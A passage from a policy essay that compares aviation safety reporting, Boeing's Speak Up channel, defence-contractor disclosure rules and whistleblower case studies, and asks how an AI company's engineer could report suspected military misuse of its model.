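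Which events these programmes should accept has been disputed before. In 2006 a contract mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for the accident to be accepted into their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). An FAA inspector complained about its acceptance, and the complaint led to an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009). According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, the auditors found inconsistent use and potential abuse, and wanted the FAA to make clear to employees that the programme was not an amnesty. The FAA has since rewritten its guidance and continues to expand the programmes. Its *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2026) lets a corporation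 cover all its employees with a single agreement.

When reports fall, it is hard to tell whether crews are making fewer mistakes or have stopped reporting them, as recent figures from two of the smaller programmes show. Charter and business operators filed 2,079 reports in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. The foundation treated the decline from the previous year as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures were working, but planned to watch for "reporting fatigue". The operators filed only 760 reports in the first half of 2026 (Air Charter Safety Foundation, 2026). A similar US Air Force programme for transport and tanker crews received 688 reports in fiscal 2024 and was heading for 543 in 2025. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats that fall as a cause for concern.

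### A neutral body for AI misuse

The Air Force programme shows that part of the US military already accepts non-punitive reporting. Congress or the Pentagon could set up something similar for AI, perhaps at a government laboratory that neither buys AI systems nor disciplines the people who use them. Its analysts would need clearances and access to the classified networks where the reports originate.

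Such a body would handle honest errors well. Suppose an engineer finds that a routine update has switched off a classifier at one headquarters. Other headquarters may be running the same version, but need-to-know rules could prevent the engineer from telling anyone there, much as United's warning never reached TWA's pilots. A cleared analyst could remove the details of the operation and alert every site that uses the model.

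Removing names from reports would protect people less than it does in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into a busy airport, but only two people may have had access to the log of phone-tracking queries. The body could wait for several similar reports before acting on any of them, but that would delay urgent warnings.

The phone-tracking queries would fit this model badly if they were deliberate. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. If a neutral AI body copied that rule, an engineer who made a convincing case that the queries were criminal would lose anonymity. The body would also destroy original reports that an investigator might need. An event review committee would be even worse, because the military customer would probably have a seat on it and the committee would have to exclude intentional violations.

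Pilots also have an incentive that the engineer lacks, because reporting to NASA may save them from a penalty for their own mistake. The engineer has done nothing wrong and is more worried about what the employer or the customer might do. A neutral body could still be a useful first place to go for someone unsure whether they had seen a mistake or an abuse, as long as it explained beforehand which reports it would pass to an inspector general and whether it would include names.

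The government could apply NASA's 10-day rule to engineers who accidentally put classified details in a hotline message. The Pentagon could do this by amending the industrial security rule so that nobody loses a clearance solely for a first accidental disclosure that they report within 10 days.

### Boeing's Speak Up channel

Boeing had many reporting channels, but outside reviewers found that its staff did not trust them. Two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing launched a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, and Congress ordered the expert review of the company's safety culture in 2020. The reviewers read more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews and published their findings in the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* in February 2024.

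The panel found that employees did not understand which reporting system to use or when. Many distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the concerns in the company's safety system. Managers who controlled pay and promotions could also be assigned to investigate reports from their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. Employees who filed a report did not always learn the outcome.

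An AI company is likely to have the same problem with reports to managers. On a small classified programme, an engineer's manager may be the only colleague cleared to hear about the phone-tracking queries, so the engineer may well raise the concern with them first. The company should require that manager to pass the concern to an authorised recipient, because otherwise it could be lost without anyone deciding to reject it.

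Boeing also employs about 1,000 people who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Like the cleared researchers OpenAI cites as a safeguard in its Pentagon deal, they are supposed to act as a check while depending on a company with a commercial interest in the result. The panel found that a reorganisation had made it harder for Boeing managers to interfere with these employees, but that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. OpenAI could reduce a similar risk by having someone outside its defence business set the cleared researchers' pay.

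In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the review panel's recommendations and was tracking the completion of each, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the company no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who filed it, lets that person follow the report's progress on a private dashboard, and has trained everyone who handles reports in confidentiality. The document also records a 220% increase in Speak Up reports between 2023 and 2024.

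The changes cannot explain the start of that increase, because the experts did not publish their findings until 26 February 2024. Speak Up reports in January and February were already more than 500% higher than in the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). A panel had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight that January, and AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked at the time whether the rise reflected a better culture or a surge in concerns after the accident. Boeing says that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which makes a purely temporary reaction less likely. Staff have apparently kept using the channel, though the company's campaign to encourage reports may explain part of the growth.

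Surveys of the employees who do work for the FAA give more direct evidence about pressure from managers. The share who perceived interference fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. The improvement began before the panel reported. About a third of those surveyed in 2024 did not respond, and they may include some of the most frightened. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023) shows that 24.1% in the 2022 survey were worried about retaliation for reporting concerns. Boeing's summary of the 2024 results does not update that figure, which would be the best measure of whether people trust the channel.

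Morale at Boeing has improved too. In a November 2025 survey, 76% of employees said they felt engaged, up eight percentage points since February (*2026 Global Sustainability Report*, 2026). *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79% are proud to work there, up 12 points from the previous survey. A mechanic can be proud of building aircraft and still not trust Speak Up, so neither result shows that the reporting problem is solved.

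### Defence contractors and the 2008 disclosure rule

Defence contractors built their ethics offices mainly to deal with fraud. In the mid-1980s, after scandals over inflated bills and overpriced spare parts, a presidential commission led by David Packard urged contractors to police themselves better. In response, large contractors founded the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct in 1986. Members promised to adopt written ethics codes, train their staff, let them report violations without fear of retribution, and voluntarily disclose violations of procurement law to the government. They also agreed to share good practice and be publicly accountable for keeping these promises.

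In 2007 the Justice Department complained that few contractors were voluntarily disclosing wrongdoing. A rule that took effect in December 2008 required contractors to disclose the crimes and false claims listed in the contractor ethics clause, as well as significant overpayments. If a company's senior managers knowingly fail to disclose credible evidence of any of these in time, the government can suspend the company or bar it from new contracts. This applies until three years after the final payment on the contract, even to contractors that do not have to run a hotline.

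Boeing is a large defence contractor as well as an aircraft maker. Its defence and space business brought in $27.2 billion of its $89.5 billion revenue in 2025. Boeing says in its sustainability report that all employees take compliance training and reaffirm its code of conduct every year. The board's audit committee reviews compliance risks at least annually, including those in the business systems that Boeing uses for defence contracts. A separate board committee hears about product safety at every meeting. Boeing's safety reports give the growth of Speak Up in percentages, which show the trend but not the number of reports per 100 employees or the number that investigations confirm.

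This system handles fraud fairly well because the evidence is usually in the contractor's own records and the government, as the victim, wants to see it. An inspector general has little reason to protect a company that billed for work it never did. But when the customer is the one misusing the product, part of the government is the suspect and holds the evidence, and the company has to decide whether to accuse the organisation that pays it. Even if the phone-tracking queries were unlawful, the AI company might have been paid the correct amount for a model that worked perfectly, and so have no overpayment to disclose.

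US arms export rules address possible misuse by foreign buyers. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme check whether these buyers keep to the conditions of sale. Neither programme covers what the US military buys for itself. Traditional arms makers also see less of how the customer uses their products, because they do not receive a list of the targets their missiles are used against. An AI company with engineers at a military headquarters may see much more, so it has more need of a procedure for reporting misuse by the customer.

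The closest precedent for the engineer comes from telecommunications. In 2003 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, learned of a secret room at the company's offices. He came to believe that the National Security Agency was using it to copy internet traffic. He retired in 2004 and took technical documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation in January 2006. The foundation sued AT&T, but in 2008 Congress gave phone companies retroactive immunity from such lawsuits. A hotline for reporting fraud against the government would have been of little use to Klein, because AT&T was helping the government.

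### Thirty whistleblower cases

All these systems are meant to resolve concerns before anyone goes to a journalist. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined people whose concerns became public anyway. They randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Intelligence is the most common, accounting for 20% of the cases, and three cases involve the NSA. The sample also includes Walter Tamosaitis from the Hanford nuclear site and John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing.

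For each case, the researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how the person reported it and why. They used interviews and press coverage, and left a field blank if the evidence was unclear. Many of their results are therefore ranges. For example, they put the share of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation at 57–67%, because 17 of the 30 clearly did and another three might have.

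Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs. At least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% feared retaliation. Only four sought anonymity. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked classified material and were later identified.

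The way Beri and Baker chose their cases could explain much of the shift from internal to external reports, so the shift is weaker evidence that internal channels fail than it appears. An employee whose manager fixes a problem after one conversation does not end up on a list of famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours well-known cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. They also point out that other research has found the same shift, which supports the pattern among people who keep pursuing a concern but does not show how often a first internal report is enough.

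The retaliation figure is similarly uncertain. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Selecting famous cases adds an error that nobody can calculate and that could go in either direction. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, but someone who loses a job quietly may never attract a reporter. The study therefore doesn't show that an engineer who reports a concern has a 60% chance of being punished.

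Beri and Baker recommend a central office for AI whistleblowers that would take anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay successful whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The advice service would help the engineer most, if its staff had the necessary clearances. The reward would work less well because it depends on a regulator fining a company, and there might be no fine if a military unit misused a model that the company had supplied lawfully.
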